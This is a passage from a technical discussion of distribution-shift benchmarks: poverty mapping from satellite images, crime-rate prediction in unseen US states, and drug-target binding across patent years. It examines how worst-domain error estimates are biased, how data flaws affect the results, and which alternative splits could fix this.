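Neither WILDS measure shows how well a model performs in each country, but other studies of the same survey locations give some idea. Yeh and colleagues predicted wealth in each country with models trained only on other countries. On average, the predictions explained 70% of the variation in wealth within a country and survey year. They explained at least 50% in every country and more than 80% in many. These percentages are squared correlations, so 70% corresponds to an R of about 0.84 and 50% to about 0.71.

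The worst country in that study thus has a far higher R than the official PovertyMap score of 0.45. The networks and training sets differ, but the main reason is probably that, as derived above, every country has both urban and rural places, and the difference between them raises the correlation within each country. The official score removes that difference, so a worst-country R would be an easier test.

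Accuracy in a country was only weakly related to its poverty rate, urbanisation, agriculture and income inequality. It was somewhat lower where wealth varied a lot within villages. Either the model's predictions are worse for these villages, or an average over 25 households is less reliable there.

In 2026, Vadlamani and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on fold A. Its correlation was 0.902 on the training data, 0.868 on other places in the same countries and 0.830 in the held-out countries. The last figure pools all ten held-out countries, five for validation and five for testing, so it doesn't show the correlation in each country. It is not directly comparable with the 0.78 reported by Koh and colleagues, which is an average over five folds with four or five test countries each. Vadlamani and colleagues also chose the final model by its results in seen countries, whereas Koh and colleagues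 used the unseen validation countries. PovertyMap correlations from different papers can therefore cover different sets of countries and pool them differently.

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) comes closer to testing each country. Conformal prediction turns single predictions into intervals. In the basic method, a researcher measures a model's errors on labelled calibration data, finds a margin that covers, say, 90% of them, and puts that margin around every new prediction. About 90% of the intervals will contain the true value if the new places are like the calibration places, but a new country may not be.

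In each trial, Lou and Luo held out one country, calibrated the intervals on the others, and measured the share of places in the held-out country whose true wealth fell outside their interval. A trial failed if that share exceeded 10%, and the aim was for no more than 5% of trials to fail. Of the four methods they compared, two do not adjust for the shift between countries, and two give more weight to calibration places whose images resemble those of the held-out country.

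| Method | Weights for the shift | Failed trials | Average share outside the interval | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian quadrature | No | 29.0% | 8.8% | 1.53 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | No | 26.4% | 8.5% | 1.54 |
| Weighted conformal risk control | Yes | 18.7% | 8.3% | 1.51 |
| Weighted Bayesian conformal prediction | Yes | 1.6% | 5.9% | 1.72 |

The average share outside the interval is below the 10% limit for all four methods, but three of them exceed the limit in 19% to 29% of trials. Weighted conformal risk control is only designed to keep the average below the limit, so its failures don't contradict its guarantee. Lou and Luo's method, the fourth, meets the 5% target, but its intervals are longer. Their average length is 1.72, which is greater than the difference between the average scores of the poorest and richest countries in the dataset (about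 −0.4 and 0.8).

These results exclude many of the hardest cases. Lou and Luo ran 2,600 trials, 200 for each of thirteen countries, and kept a trial only if the images from the new country were similar enough to the calibration images. Only 747 trials passed, and they came from nine of the countries. The failure rates are pooled across those nine, and the failures may be concentrated in one or two of them.

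The new method's weights correct only for covariate shift. If similar-looking places differ in wealth between countries, the intervals can fail in a way that the images don't reveal. Lou and Luo note that only new survey data would reveal the failure. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) recommends such checks across populations and regions before governments base policy on wealth estimates from sources such as mobile phone data.

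### Errors that leave R unchanged

A model can have a high R and still be wrong about the level of wealth. The model trained by Vadlamani and colleagues had an R of 0.830, but in the ten held-out countries of fold A its average prediction was 0.115, while the true average was −0.049. It overestimated wealth by 0.164 on average, more than a tenth of the difference in wealth between the poorest and the richest country.

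Overestimating every village's wealth by 0.164 doesn't affect an aid programme that only ranks villages. But a programme that helps every village below a fixed line would exclude those whose true wealth is less than 0.164 below it. If the overestimate differs between countries, a programme that divides its money between them would give too little to the countries with the largest overestimates.

The scale of the predictions also matters. Halving the distance of every prediction from the average leaves R unchanged but moves the predictions for the poorest villages closer to the middle. Even predictions with the right scale vary less than true wealth, because a model that minimises squared error stays close to the average when the image contains little information about wealth. Suppose that wealth in a group is normally distributed, R within the group is 0.5, and the poverty line is one standard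 deviation below the average. About 16% of places are then below the line. The predictions have half the spread of true wealth, so only about 2% of them fall below it, and a programme that relied on them would miss at least six out of seven eligible places.

A small local survey can correct an overestimate when the aim is to estimate a country's average wealth. Vadlamani and colleagues build on prediction-powered inference, which combines model predictions f(x) for N places without survey data with survey results for n places:

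$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

The first term is the average prediction. The second is the average error at the surveyed places, so if the model overestimates wealth by 0.164, this term is about −0.164 and cancels the overestimate.

With 200 surveyed places in the held-out countries of fold A, a version that also adjusts the weight of the predictions had a mean squared error 0.31 times that of the survey results alone. Learning a further correction from the same 200 places, using features such as the country and whether a place was urban, reduced the ratio to 0.26.

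R is a good guide to the benefit in this case. When only a small share of places is surveyed, the mean squared error of the adjusted version is about 1 − R² times that of the survey alone. For an R of 0.83, this factor is 0.31, which matches the result. A high R therefore shows that a map is useful to someone who can correct its level and scale with local data. For a country with no survey data, the RMSE would be more informative.

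### Using poverty maps to allocate aid

Finding individual poor neighbourhoods is harder than estimating an average, because the errors no longer cancel out. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a larger dataset of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Its labels use a different asset index, which runs from 0 to 100. For neighbourhoods in areas held out of training, the model explains 75% of the variation in wealth. That is near the top of the 56% to 76% range in eight recent papers, although most of the countries were also in the training data.

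Even so, half of its 90% prediction intervals are at least 28.7 points long. An interval of this length around the average level of wealth runs from 18.1 to 46.8. Households at the lower end have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the upper end have televisions and refrigerators. About 40% of the neighbourhoods in the dataset lie within this range.

With a poverty line at 20 points, the model's single predictions misclassified 20.1% of the neighbourhoods below the line and 13.3% of those above it. Pettersson and colleagues reduced both error rates to 5% by leaving uncertain cases unclassified. They used labelled neighbourhoods on each side of the line to set separate safety margins, and classified a new neighbourhood only if its whole interval was on one side. They could classify 69.3% of neighbourhoods this way, and the rest would need a survey.

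They then simulated an aid programme in 17 countries, using a model for each country that was trained only on the others. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods in a country were eligible. The budget was just enough to survey every neighbourhood once, and any money not spent on surveys went to aid. Their procedure first rules out neighbourhoods that are very likely ineligible, within a chosen limit on how many eligible ones it may miss. It gives aid without a survey to those that are very likely eligible and sends interviewers to the rest.

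On average over the 17 countries, this procedure delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood than surveying everyone or dividing the money equally. This held for every tested limit on the share of eligible neighbourhoods missed, from 0% to 30%. In a map for one of these limits, the procedure mostly gave aid directly in poorer rural areas, while surveys were common in and around cities.

The procedure needs a small survey in each country to set its safety margins, and Pettersson and colleagues expect margins from an earlier context to be unreliable in a new one. The limit on missed neighbourhoods is an average over the whole country, so a programme could miss 5% of eligible neighbourhoods overall and a much larger share of those in cities. Separate margins for urban and rural areas could probably fix this, given enough survey data for both, but Pettersson and colleagues left that for later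 work.

Whether urban or rural areas are harder to predict depends on the data. In PovertyMap, R is lower in rural areas. By contrast, *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026), which combines satellite and mobile phone data, reports a rank correlation between predicted and measured wealth of 0.756 in rural areas and 0.516 in urban areas. Part of this difference may be due to the narrower range of wealth scores in urban areas, since a narrower range lowers a correlation even if the errors are no larger.

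The same study measured what share of the poorest places a model would find. With satellite data alone, one type of model identified 69% of the 25 poorest districts, but only 44% of the 100 poorest local areas within districts. Adding phone records and further image features raised these figures to 86% and 55%. So a map that works well for choosing districts can still miss about half of the poorest local areas.

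Better predictions would not help poor places that the wealth index does not identify as poor. In this study, all 1,925 local areas below the poverty threshold used for training were rural, so aid targeted with a model that reproduced the index perfectly would still not reach poor people in cities. The study concludes that urban programmes need a separate measure of deprivation within cities.

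## Predicting crime rates in unseen US states

On the Communities and Crime task, the worst-domain error is the model's highest RMSE among nine unseen US states. These states average only about 41 communities each, so part of the gap between the average and worst-state errors comes from chance.

### What the dataset contains

According to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the dataset's creators originally wanted to build software that would help US police departments find similar communities and exchange experience with them. Law enforcement officials and academics helped choose the attributes. The version in the UCI archive instead comes with the task of predicting violent crime.

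That version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), has 1,994 communities. Of the 122 attributes, 23 come from the police survey, and most of the others describe income, age, ethnicity, families and housing. The label is based on the FBI's crime counts:

$$\text{rate} = 100{,}000 \times \frac{\text{murders} + \text{rapes} + \text{robberies} + \text{assaults}}{\text{population}}$$

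Michael Redmond, who compiled the dataset, rescaled every attribute and the label to run from 0 to 1, and set all values more than three standard deviations above the mean to 1. A second version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), contains the original values. The mean rate is 589 violent crimes per 100,000 people and the standard deviation is 615, so all rates from about 2,430 to the maximum of 4,877 have a label of 1.

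Low rates are much more common than high ones. The median label is 0.15, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counts 122 communities, or 6.1%, with a label above 0.7.

The version with the original values also has the number of communities in each state. It covers 2,215 communities in 48 states, counting the District of Columbia as one. California has 279, New Jersey 211 and Texas 162. Half of the states have 26 or fewer, and Delaware, Kansas and the District of Columbia have one each.

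Yao and colleagues used a split with 1,390 communities in 31 training states, 231 in six validation states, and 373 in nine test states. Their description of the split doesn't name the test states, so readers can't tell whether the 373 communities come from nine states of similar size or from one very large state and eight small ones.

### Missing data and doubtful crime counts

The police survey covered departments with at least 100 officers and a random sample of smaller ones. As a result, 22 of the 23 police attributes are missing for 1,675 communities, or 84%. Yao and colleagues filled each gap with the attribute's average, so these 22 inputs are the same for most communities. The remaining attribute, the percentage of officers in drug units, comes from the same survey but has no gaps. Its median is zero, so a zero probably means "unknown" for most communities.

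The violent crime rate is also missing for 221 communities, many of them in Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan, because states disagreed about how to count rapes and the total can't be calculated without that count. The rescaled version leaves these communities out, so it has 1,994 communities from 46 states instead of 48. The benchmark therefore can't measure how well a model would do in the two missing states, and it underrepresents part of the Midwest.

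The population figures used to calculate the rates can also be wrong, and a figure that is a fifth too low makes the crime rate a quarter too high. *Modelling Interactions in High-dimensional Data with Backtracking* (2012), a statistics paper that uses the data as an example, describes several of the FBI's population figures as suspect. It drops every community where the FBI and census figures differ by a factor of more than 1.25, which removes 91 of the 1,994 communities with a known crime rate (about 5%) and leaves 1,903. The three parts of the split by Yao and colleagues add up to 1,994, so the benchmark still includes the doubtful communities.

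Chance variation in a single year's count is a smaller problem. A community with the median population of 22,792 and the median rate of 374 per 100,000 people has about 85 violent crimes a year. If crimes occurred independently, this number would typically vary by about nine, which corresponds to 0.017 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The FBI warns that using these figures to evaluate communities is simplistic because they leave out many relevant factors. For example, a town with many visitors has more crime per resident than a similar town with few. The dataset has no attribute for visitors, so a model will tend to predict too little crime in a state with many tourist towns. This would be concept shift, and differences in how states record offences would have a similar effect.

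Researchers who use the dataset often assume covariate shift instead. *Semi-supervised Regression Analysis with Model Misspecification and High-dimensional Data* (2024) keeps the crime rates for New Jersey's 211 communities, hides those for the other 1,782, and treats the difference between states as a shift in the attributes alone. This assumption is convenient for testing a method, but the problems with visitors and rape counts make it doubtful that it describes crime accurately.

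### The result for ordinary training

Yao and colleagues trained a small three-layer neural network on the 1,390 training communities. With ERM, its RMSE averages 0.134 in the test states and is 0.173 in the worst one. In the original units, these errors are about 325 and 420 violent crimes per 100,000 people. The average error is nearly as large as the median rate of 374.

The model is still much better than a constant guess. Predicting the mean for every community would give an RMSE equal to the label's standard deviation, which is 0.23 over the whole dataset. If the test states have a similar spread, ERM explains about two thirds of the variation:

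$$1 - \frac{0.134^2}{0.23^2} \approx 0.66$$

Much of this accuracy is possible with a single attribute. The percentage of children who live with two parents has a correlation of −0.74 with the crime rate, so a straight line fitted to that attribute would have an RMSE of about 0.155 over all 1,994 communities. The network's RMSE is lower, at 0.134, even though it was measured in states the network wasn't trained on. But the results for Crime include no score for new communities in the training states, so they don't show how much accuracy the model loses in a new state.

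### Why the worst of nine estimates is too high

A state's RMSE is an estimate based on a limited number of communities. Suppose a state has n communities, and the model's errors there are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of σ. The state's true RMSE is then σ. Each squared error has a mean of σ² and a variance of 2σ⁴, so the mean squared error (MSE) has this standard error:

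$$\text{SE}(\text{MSE}) = \sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

A small change in MSE changes its square root, the RMSE, by 1/(2σ) times as much. Dividing by 2σ therefore gives the standard error of the RMSE:

$$\text{SE}(\text{RMSE}) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

The nine states have 373 communities in total, so the average number per state, n, is about 41. If the true RMSE is 0.134, the standard error of one state's measured RMSE is 0.134/√(2n), or about 0.015. Measured RMSE can therefore easily be 0.12 in one state and 0.15 in another even when the model is equally good in both.

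Picking the worst state means picking the highest of nine such estimates, which is likely to be one that chance has pushed up. The size of this effect depends on the expected maximum of nine independent draws z from a standard normal distribution. For the maximum to equal z, one of the nine draws has to be z and the other eight have to be lower:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d} z_d\Big] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 9\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^8\,dz \approx 1.49$$

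Here φ is the normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw is below z. If all nine states have a true RMSE of 0.134, the expected figure for the worst one is:

$$0.134 + 1.49 \times 0.0147 \approx 0.156$$

A model that is equally good in every state would therefore have a worst-state RMSE of 0.156 on average. The expected maximum rises with the number of domains, from 0.56 standard errors with two to 0.85 with three and 1.49 with nine, so a benchmark with more test domains of the same size will tend to have a higher worst-domain error even if the model is equally good in all of them.

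The same calculation gives 0.143 for C-Mixup, starting from its average RMSE of 0.123. C-Mixup's scores on this task are in dispute. The table compares both methods with the figures that Yao and colleagues report. The table's third row uses unequal state sizes, which are explained below.

| | ERM | C-Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Reported average RMSE | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| Expected worst state, equal sizes | 0.156 | 0.143 |
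| Expected worst state, unequal sizes | 0.169 | 0.155 |
| Reported worst state | 0.173 | 0.146 |

If the states are equal in size, chance alone accounts for 0.022 of ERM's 0.039 gap between the average and the worst state, and for 0.020 of C-Mixup's 0.023 gap. If the states were also equally hard, C-Mixup's worst-state error would be 0.146 or higher about one time in three, while ERM's would be 0.173 or higher only about 4% of the time. The ERM result is some evidence that ERM does worse in at least one state than in the others.

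C-Mixup's worst-state RMSE is 0.027 lower than ERM's. About 0.013 of this would follow from its lower average RMSE alone, since lowering the RMSE in every state also lowers the expected worst-state RMSE. The other 0.014 could be a real improvement in a difficult state or chance.

### What the calculation assumes

The number of communities per state varies widely in the dataset, and states with few communities have much larger standard errors. The next table applies the formula to some of the states, using counts that include communities later removed for lacking a crime rate.

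| State | Communities | Standard error of an RMSE of 0.134 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 279 | 0.006 |
| Ohio | 111 | 0.009 |
| Alabama | 43 | 0.014 |
| Louisiana | 22 | 0.020 |
| New Mexico | 10 | 0.030 |
| Nevada | 5 | 0.042 |

Small states are therefore more likely to have the highest error by chance. They are also more likely to have the lowest, but that doesn't affect the worst-domain figure. Suppose the nine test states had 5, 10, 15, 20, 28, 35, 45, 90 and 125 communities. These sizes are invented, but they are within the range of the real ones and add up to 373. The expected worst-domain figure would then rise to about 0.169 for ERM and 0.155 for C-Mixup. ERM's reported 0.173 would no longer be unusual, and C-Mixup's 0.146 would be lower than expected. The approximation is rough for a state with five communities, and it breaks down for a state with only one, where the RMSE is the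 size of a single error.

Normal errors are another doubtful assumption. A few communities have very high crime rates, and the model probably makes some very large errors on them. For errors with kurtosis κ, a measure of how common extreme values are, the standard error is:

$$\text{SE}(\text{RMSE}) \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\kappa - 1}{4n}}$$

The normal distribution has a κ of 3, which gives the earlier formula. With a κ of 6, the standard error is 1.6 times as large, and the expected worst error among nine equal states is about 0.169, even if all have the same number of communities.

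The upward bias is smaller if the states differ in difficulty. When one state is much harder than the rest, it comes out worst almost every time, and its measured RMSE is roughly right on average. The bias is largest, and the worst-state figure most misleading, when the states are about equally hard. Subtracting 0.022 from every reported worst-state figure would therefore be wrong.

The communities aren't a random sample. The dataset was meant to include every community found in both the census and the crime data, and all of them have more than 10,000 people. The state with the highest RMSE is where a model did worst on these communities in 1995, and that result has no sampling error. But researchers use the figure to judge how a method would do on other data, such as another year's crime rates or communities outside the dataset, so chance variation in the year and the set of communities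 still matters.

### Why a spread over seeds misses this

For the worst state, the standard deviation over the three seeds is 0.009 with ERM and 0.002 with C-Mixup. Every run uses the same nine states and the same 373 communities, so the standard deviation reflects only the randomness of training, which is a larger problem on SkillCraft. If a state happens to contain a few communities with unusual crime rates, its RMSE is high in all three runs, and the standard deviation doesn't capture this effect.

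C-Mixup's average RMSE has a standard deviation of 0.000 over seeds, to three decimal places. The formula above gives a standard error of about 0.0045 for an RMSE over 373 communities. For the worst of nine equal states, randomly choosing communities would produce a standard deviation of about 0.008, four times that of C-Mixup's worst-state RMSE over seeds.

Neither more seeds nor results from other papers that use the same split would help. Yao and colleagues provide their version of the data for download. *First-Order Manifold Data Augmentation for Regression Learning* (2024), which introduces another way of creating training examples, has a split with the same numbers of states and communities in each part. Sharing a split makes scores easier to compare, but it also means that the results all depend on whatever is unusual about the nine test states. If researchers keep the methods that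 do well on these states, the best published scores will gradually become too optimistic.

### Measuring the worst state more reliably

One remedy is to bootstrap the communities. For each test state, a researcher draws as many communities as the state has, with replacement, then recomputes the state's RMSE and records the highest across states. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the worst-state RMSE depends on individual communities. The model doesn't need retraining because its predictions stay the same. To compare two methods, the researcher should use the same resampled communities for both and look at the difference in worst-state RMSE, since an unusual community often raises the error of both.

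Bootstrapping shows the uncertainty but doesn't remove the bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) examines this problem in measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups of people. These measures are too high on average because they include random differences between groups as well as real ones, so they can show a disparity even when the model performs equally well for every group. Bootstrap intervals around them miss the true value much more often than they should.

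The worst-state figure has the same problem. The measured RMSEs already differ by chance, and resampling adds a second round of chance differences of about the same size. Two independent sources of equal size increase the standard deviation by a factor of √2. For nine equal states with a true RMSE of 0.134, the expected worst figure is 0.156 in the original data and about 0.165 in the resampled data:

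$$0.134 + 1.49 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.0147 \approx 0.165$$

An interval centred on 0.165 would be even further from the truth than the original estimate.

A correction has to remove the part of the variation that comes from chance. The variance of the measured state RMSEs is roughly the true variance between states plus the average squared standard error. Suppose the nine measured RMSEs have a standard deviation of 0.020, and each has a standard error of 0.0147. The estimated true standard deviation is then:

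$$\sqrt{0.020^2 - 0.0147^2} \approx 0.014$$

In this example, slightly less than half of the measured variance reflects real differences between states. A sensible estimate of each state's RMSE is therefore a little more than halfway from the measured value to the average. For a worst state measured at 0.173, the estimate would be about 0.152. When states differ in size, the estimates for small states move further than those for large ones. This calculation requires the RMSE and the number of communities for every test state, which papers could easily publish but the usual results tables leave out.

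A simpler method is to split each state's communities into two halves, use one half to find the state with the highest RMSE, and measure that state's RMSE on the other half. The second half isn't used to choose the state, so the upward bias disappears. But with about 20 communities per half, the first step will often pick the wrong state, and the result then underestimates the RMSE of the truly worst state.

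None of these methods deals with the choice of the nine test states. There are more than a billion ways to choose nine states out of 46, and Yao and colleagues report results for one. Dividing the states into five folds, as PovertyMap does with countries, would test each state once and give an error for all 46. The dataset is small enough that this would take little compute. The folds would not be fully independent, because their training sets overlap, but having the lowest error in all five would be much stronger evidence for a method than having the lowest error on a single split.

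Researchers can also set a minimum size for a test domain. By the formula above, the standard error is 10% of the RMSE with 50 communities and 5% with 200. In the version with the original values, only 11 of the 48 states have at least 50 communities, and only California and New Jersey have at least 200. A minimum of 20 is more practical. It would exclude 14 states but only 99 of the 2,215 communities.

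If small states are excluded, nobody would notice if the model failed there. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* raises this objection to dropping small groups in general, since the people in them may already be at a disadvantage. Merging small neighbouring states into regions would keep their communities in the test, although a good result in one state could then hide a bad one in another. *Multi-Source Transfer Learning of Sparse Single-Index Models* (2026) also uses larger domains, forming three of roughly equal size from the state identifier. With only three domains, the expected maximum error is also closer to the average, but the test covers fewer distinct places.

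## Predicting drug-target binding in later years

Many drugs work by binding to a protein and blocking its activity. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so researchers use models to predict which molecules will bind strongly to a given protein. The drug-target interaction (DTI) task tests such a model on patents from later years than its training data. With ordinary training, the model performs only slightly worse in its worst test year than on average. But each year's data includes both proteins from the training data and new ones, so a model can do about equally well in every year and still do badly on new proteins.

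### The label and the patent data

The model receives two strings. One is the molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as characters (ethanol is CCO). The other is the protein's amino acid sequence, with one letter per amino acid.

The label is based on a laboratory measurement called IC50, according to McNutt, Adduri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Structure-Aware Virtual Screening to Billions of Molecules with SPRINT*. *Can LLMs Reason Over Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?* (2025) defines IC50 as the concentration of a substance required to inhibit 50% of a biological target. A lower IC50 therefore means a more potent molecule. The values span many powers of ten, so researchers usually work with the negative logarithm:

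$$\text{pIC}_{50} = -\log_{10}(\text{IC}_{50}\text{ in moles per litre})$$

An IC50 of 1 micromole per litre gives a value of 6, and 10 nanomoles per litre gives 8.

*Therapeutics Data Commons* (Huang, Fu et al., 2021) builds the benchmark from the drug-target pairs in BindingDB that have patent information. BindingDB is a public database that now has about 3.17 million measurements from patents and the scientific literature, covering 11,382 proteins and 1.39 million molecules. Each domain consists of the pairs patented in one year. Companies usually keep the dates of their work on particular proteins and molecules private, so the benchmark uses the patent year as a proxy.

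The benchmark splits the data by year because companies keep moving to new proteins, or to new classes of molecules for known proteins. Researchers had mostly tested models on random splits, where a test pair is new but its molecule and its protein both appear in other training pairs. The model trains on pairs from 2013 to 2018, with a random 20% set aside for validation.

Accounts differ on when the test period ends. Yao and colleagues give the test years as 2019 and 2020. Huang and colleagues and the benchmark's own page, Therapeutics Data Commons' *Drug-Target Interaction Domain Generalization Benchmark Group*, give 2019 to 2021, so the official benchmark has three test years. Yao and colleagues may have left out 2021 or misstated the period, and their scores are compatible with either. For ordinary training, they report an average R of 0.464 and a worst-year R of 0.429. If the average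 is a mean over years, then with two test years the other year has an R of about 0.50, and with three the other two average about 0.48.

### The DeepDTA model

Both teams use a neural network called DeepDTA as the underlying model. *DeepDTA* (2018) introduced it to predict binding from the two strings alone, without the three-dimensional structure of the molecule attached to the protein. Few such structures were available at the time. The main public archive had 25,000 molecules bound to proteins, according to the review *Drug-Target Interaction/Affinity Prediction* (2025).

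DeepDTA first encodes the characters of each string as numbers. Each string then goes through its own block of three convolutional layers, as *ResDTA* (2023) describes. A convolutional layer slides small filters along the string, and each filter responds to a short pattern, such as part of a ring or a few neighbouring amino acids. The second and third layers have more filters and combine these short patterns into longer ones. A max-pooling layer then keeps the strongest responses. The network joins the results for the molecule and the protein and passes them through three fully connected layers, which output the predicted binding.

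The network combines information about the molecule and the protein only after the convolutional blocks. It can reduce its training error by learning which proteins have stronger binders in the data, without learning how the molecule and protein fit together. This raises pooled R, as distinguishing towns from villages does on PovertyMap. If differences between proteins accounted for 20% of the variation in binding, a model that predicted only the right average for each protein would have an R of √0.2, or about 0.45, close to the result for ordinary training. It would be useless to a chemist choosing between molecules for one protein. R computed within each protein would show whether a model can help with that choice.

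### Why the worst year is close to the average

Huang and colleagues report that ordinary training gives an R of 0.703 on the validation pairs from 2013 to 2018 and 0.427 in the test years. Training methods designed for domain shift did only slightly better, reaching at most 0.433. The drop of 0.276 with ordinary training is about eight times the gap of 0.035 that Yao and colleagues report between the average and the worst year.

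Part of this drop comes from how the validation set is drawn, not from the passage of time. A patent typically covers a family of related molecules, so a random validation set contains close relatives of the training molecules. These relatives improve the in-distribution score, as neighbours do on PovertyMap.

The gap between the average and the worst year is small partly because the task has few test years. The expected gap grows with the number of domains, as in the calculation for Crime. If a gap of 0.035 is typical for two or three years, the same variation between years would produce a gap of 0.06 to 0.09 across nine years. Crime has nine test states, so its larger gap relative to the average is not good evidence that states differ more than years do.

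The test years are also all later than the training data. If the model does worse on recent patents in general, both its average score and its worst-year score fall. The gap between them would probably be wider for the same model if the test set mixed earlier and later years.

The gap is also small compared with differences between research teams' results. The average R for ordinary training is 0.427 in one paper and 0.464 in the other, a difference of 0.037. Leaving out 2021 could explain the whole difference only if R in that year were about 0.35. Differences in how the teams trained the network could also explain it.

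The one in four chance that a new domain is worse than all three test domains applies only if the domains are random draws from one source, but years may follow a trend. If patents move steadily away from the training data, R falls each year, and the next year is likely to be worse than any in the test. Detecting such a decline requires R for each year, not just the average and the minimum.

Researchers could also get more test years by moving the cut-off. They could train on 2013 to 2015 and test on 2016, then train on 2013 to 2016 and test on 2017, and so on up to 2021. This would give six test years, each directly following the last year of its training data.

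### What changes from one year to the next

Patent year is a proxy for several changes that happen together and pose different problems for a model. The year itself has no direct effect on how a molecule binds.

New chemical series change the molecules, often for proteins already in the training data. This can be pure covariate shift, since the same molecule and protein would bind equally strongly in any year. New protein targets also change only the inputs, but the model then has to predict binding to the new protein from data on other proteins.

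Changes in laboratory tests, or assays, can produce concept shift. For a molecule that competes with an enzyme's natural substrate, a standard formula relates IC50 to the inhibition constant K_i, which measures the strength of binding itself:

$$\text{IC}_{50} = K_i\left(1 + \frac{[S]}{K_m}\right)$$

Here [S] is the substrate concentration, and K_m is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme works at half its maximum speed. A laboratory that sets [S] equal to K_m measures an IC50 of 2K_i, while one that uses nine times as much substrate measures 10K_i. The labels for the same pair then differ by log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7, and the model's input contains no information that would account for the difference.

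Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assay-Aware BindingDB*, tested how much such information helps. They used language models to extract the assay type and conditions from the original papers for 74,425 pairs, and gave these details to a binding model as extra input. On papers held out of training, R rose from 0.64 to 0.67 and the mean squared error fell from 1.27 to 1.19. Accuracy did not improve for isothermal titration calorimetry, which measures the heat of binding directly, without a fluorescent or radioactive label or a fixed surface. This suggests that part of the error in the other assays comes from how laboratories measured binding. But the gain is modest, so such assay differences probably don't explain most of the drop in later years.

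The proportions of these changes in each test year are unclear. McNutt and colleagues warn that splitting by time still leaks information, because companies often develop new drugs for established proteins and reuse existing drugs for new ones. A drug-target pair from 2020 can therefore include a protein that appears in many training examples.

### Splits by unseen molecule or protein

Other splits isolate these changes. *A large dataset curation and benchmark for drug target interaction* (2024) distinguishes a lenient split, where only the molecule-protein pair has to be new, from a cold-ligand split, where no test molecule appears in training, and a cold-target split, where no test protein appears in training.

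In *Beyond Random Splits*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) compared stricter versions of these splits on 718,800 pairs with K_i measurements. They kept similar molecules or proteins together, so that a test protein was not just a slight variant of a training protein. They trained 12 models on each split. The label is the negative logarithm of K_i and has a standard deviation of 1.52.

| Split | New in the test data | Mean RMSE of the 12 models |
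|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Core structures of molecules | 0.950 |
| Fingerprint cluster | Groups of similar molecules | 0.945 |
| Protein cluster | Groups of similar proteins | 1.299 |
| Dual | Both molecules and proteins | 1.321 |

These are validation results, and results on a separate test set follow a similar pattern. If the labels in each split vary as much as in the whole dataset, the models explain about 61% of the variation for new core structures but only 27% for new proteins. McNutt and colleagues also found new proteins harder in a simpler task, predicting whether a pair binds. The smaller version of their model scored 0.936 on an ordinary split, 0.906 on unseen drugs and 0.849 on unseen proteins, where 1 is perfect.

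A split by year can hide a failure of this size. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 0.95 on familiar proteins and 1.30 on new ones, and that new proteins make up 10% of the pairs in one test year and 20% in the next. The errors for the two years are:

$$\sqrt{0.9\times 0.95^2 + 0.1\times 1.30^2} \approx 0.99 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{0.8\times 0.95^2 + 0.2\times 1.30^2} \approx 1.03$$

The worst year's RMSE is only 0.02 above the two-year average, although the RMSE is 0.35 higher on new proteins than on familiar ones. The shares of new proteins are invented, but the first difference is also much smaller than the second whenever new proteins are a minority in every year.

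The choice of split can also change which model looks best. Chung and colleagues ranked their 12 models on each split and compared the order of all 66 pairs. Only 7 pairs changed order between the two splits by molecule, but 20 did between the scaffold and protein splits, and 51 did between the scaffold and dual splits. One model came first on the scaffold, fingerprint and protein splits and last on the dual split.

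But the models' rankings on new proteins are unreliable. The model that ranked first on the protein split's validation data ranked eighth on its test data. The rise in error on new proteins is therefore better established than the ranking of the models.

The split by year is still needed because it matches the mix of pairs that a company will meet better than splits by molecule or protein do. Researchers could keep the test years and divide each one into four groups, according to whether the molecule and the protein are each familiar or new. The result for the worst group would be more informative than the result for the worst year.

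### Why the number of pairs overstates the evidence

Binding datasets are large, but many of their pairs share a protein. The data that Chung and colleagues used has 718,800 pairs and only 3,704 proteins, an average of 194 pairs per protein. If a model overestimates a protein's binding to one molecule, it probably does the same for many of the other molecules paired with that protein, so these errors are not independent evidence about the model.

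A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a test set has P proteins with m pairs each, and the errors of two pairs that share a protein have a correlation of ρ. For estimating an average error, the Pm pairs are worth only this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Pm}{1 + (m-1)\rho} \;<\; \frac{P}{\rho}$$

With m at 194 and ρ at 0.1, about 20 pairs are worth one independent pair. Adding more molecules for the same proteins can't raise the effective number of independent pairs above P/ρ. A test year with 50 proteins would be worth fewer than 500 independent pairs, even if it had 10,000 pairs.

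The standard error of a correlation is roughly (1 − R²)/√n. For an R of 0.464, it is 0.008 with 10,000 independent pairs and 0.035 with 500, which is as large as the gap between the average and the worst year. As on Crime, the standard deviations over seeds (0.014 for the average and 0.004 for the worst year) don't include this uncertainty.

Chung and colleagues measured the effect by resampling whole groups instead of single pairs. They computed a 95% interval for the difference in RMSE between two of their models. The interval was 0.03 wide on the scaffold split, where they resampled groups of molecules, and 0.33 wide on the protein split, where they resampled groups of proteins and the interval included zero. The scaffold interval may still be too narrow, since resampling molecules does not account for the proteins they share.

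### The public leaderboard

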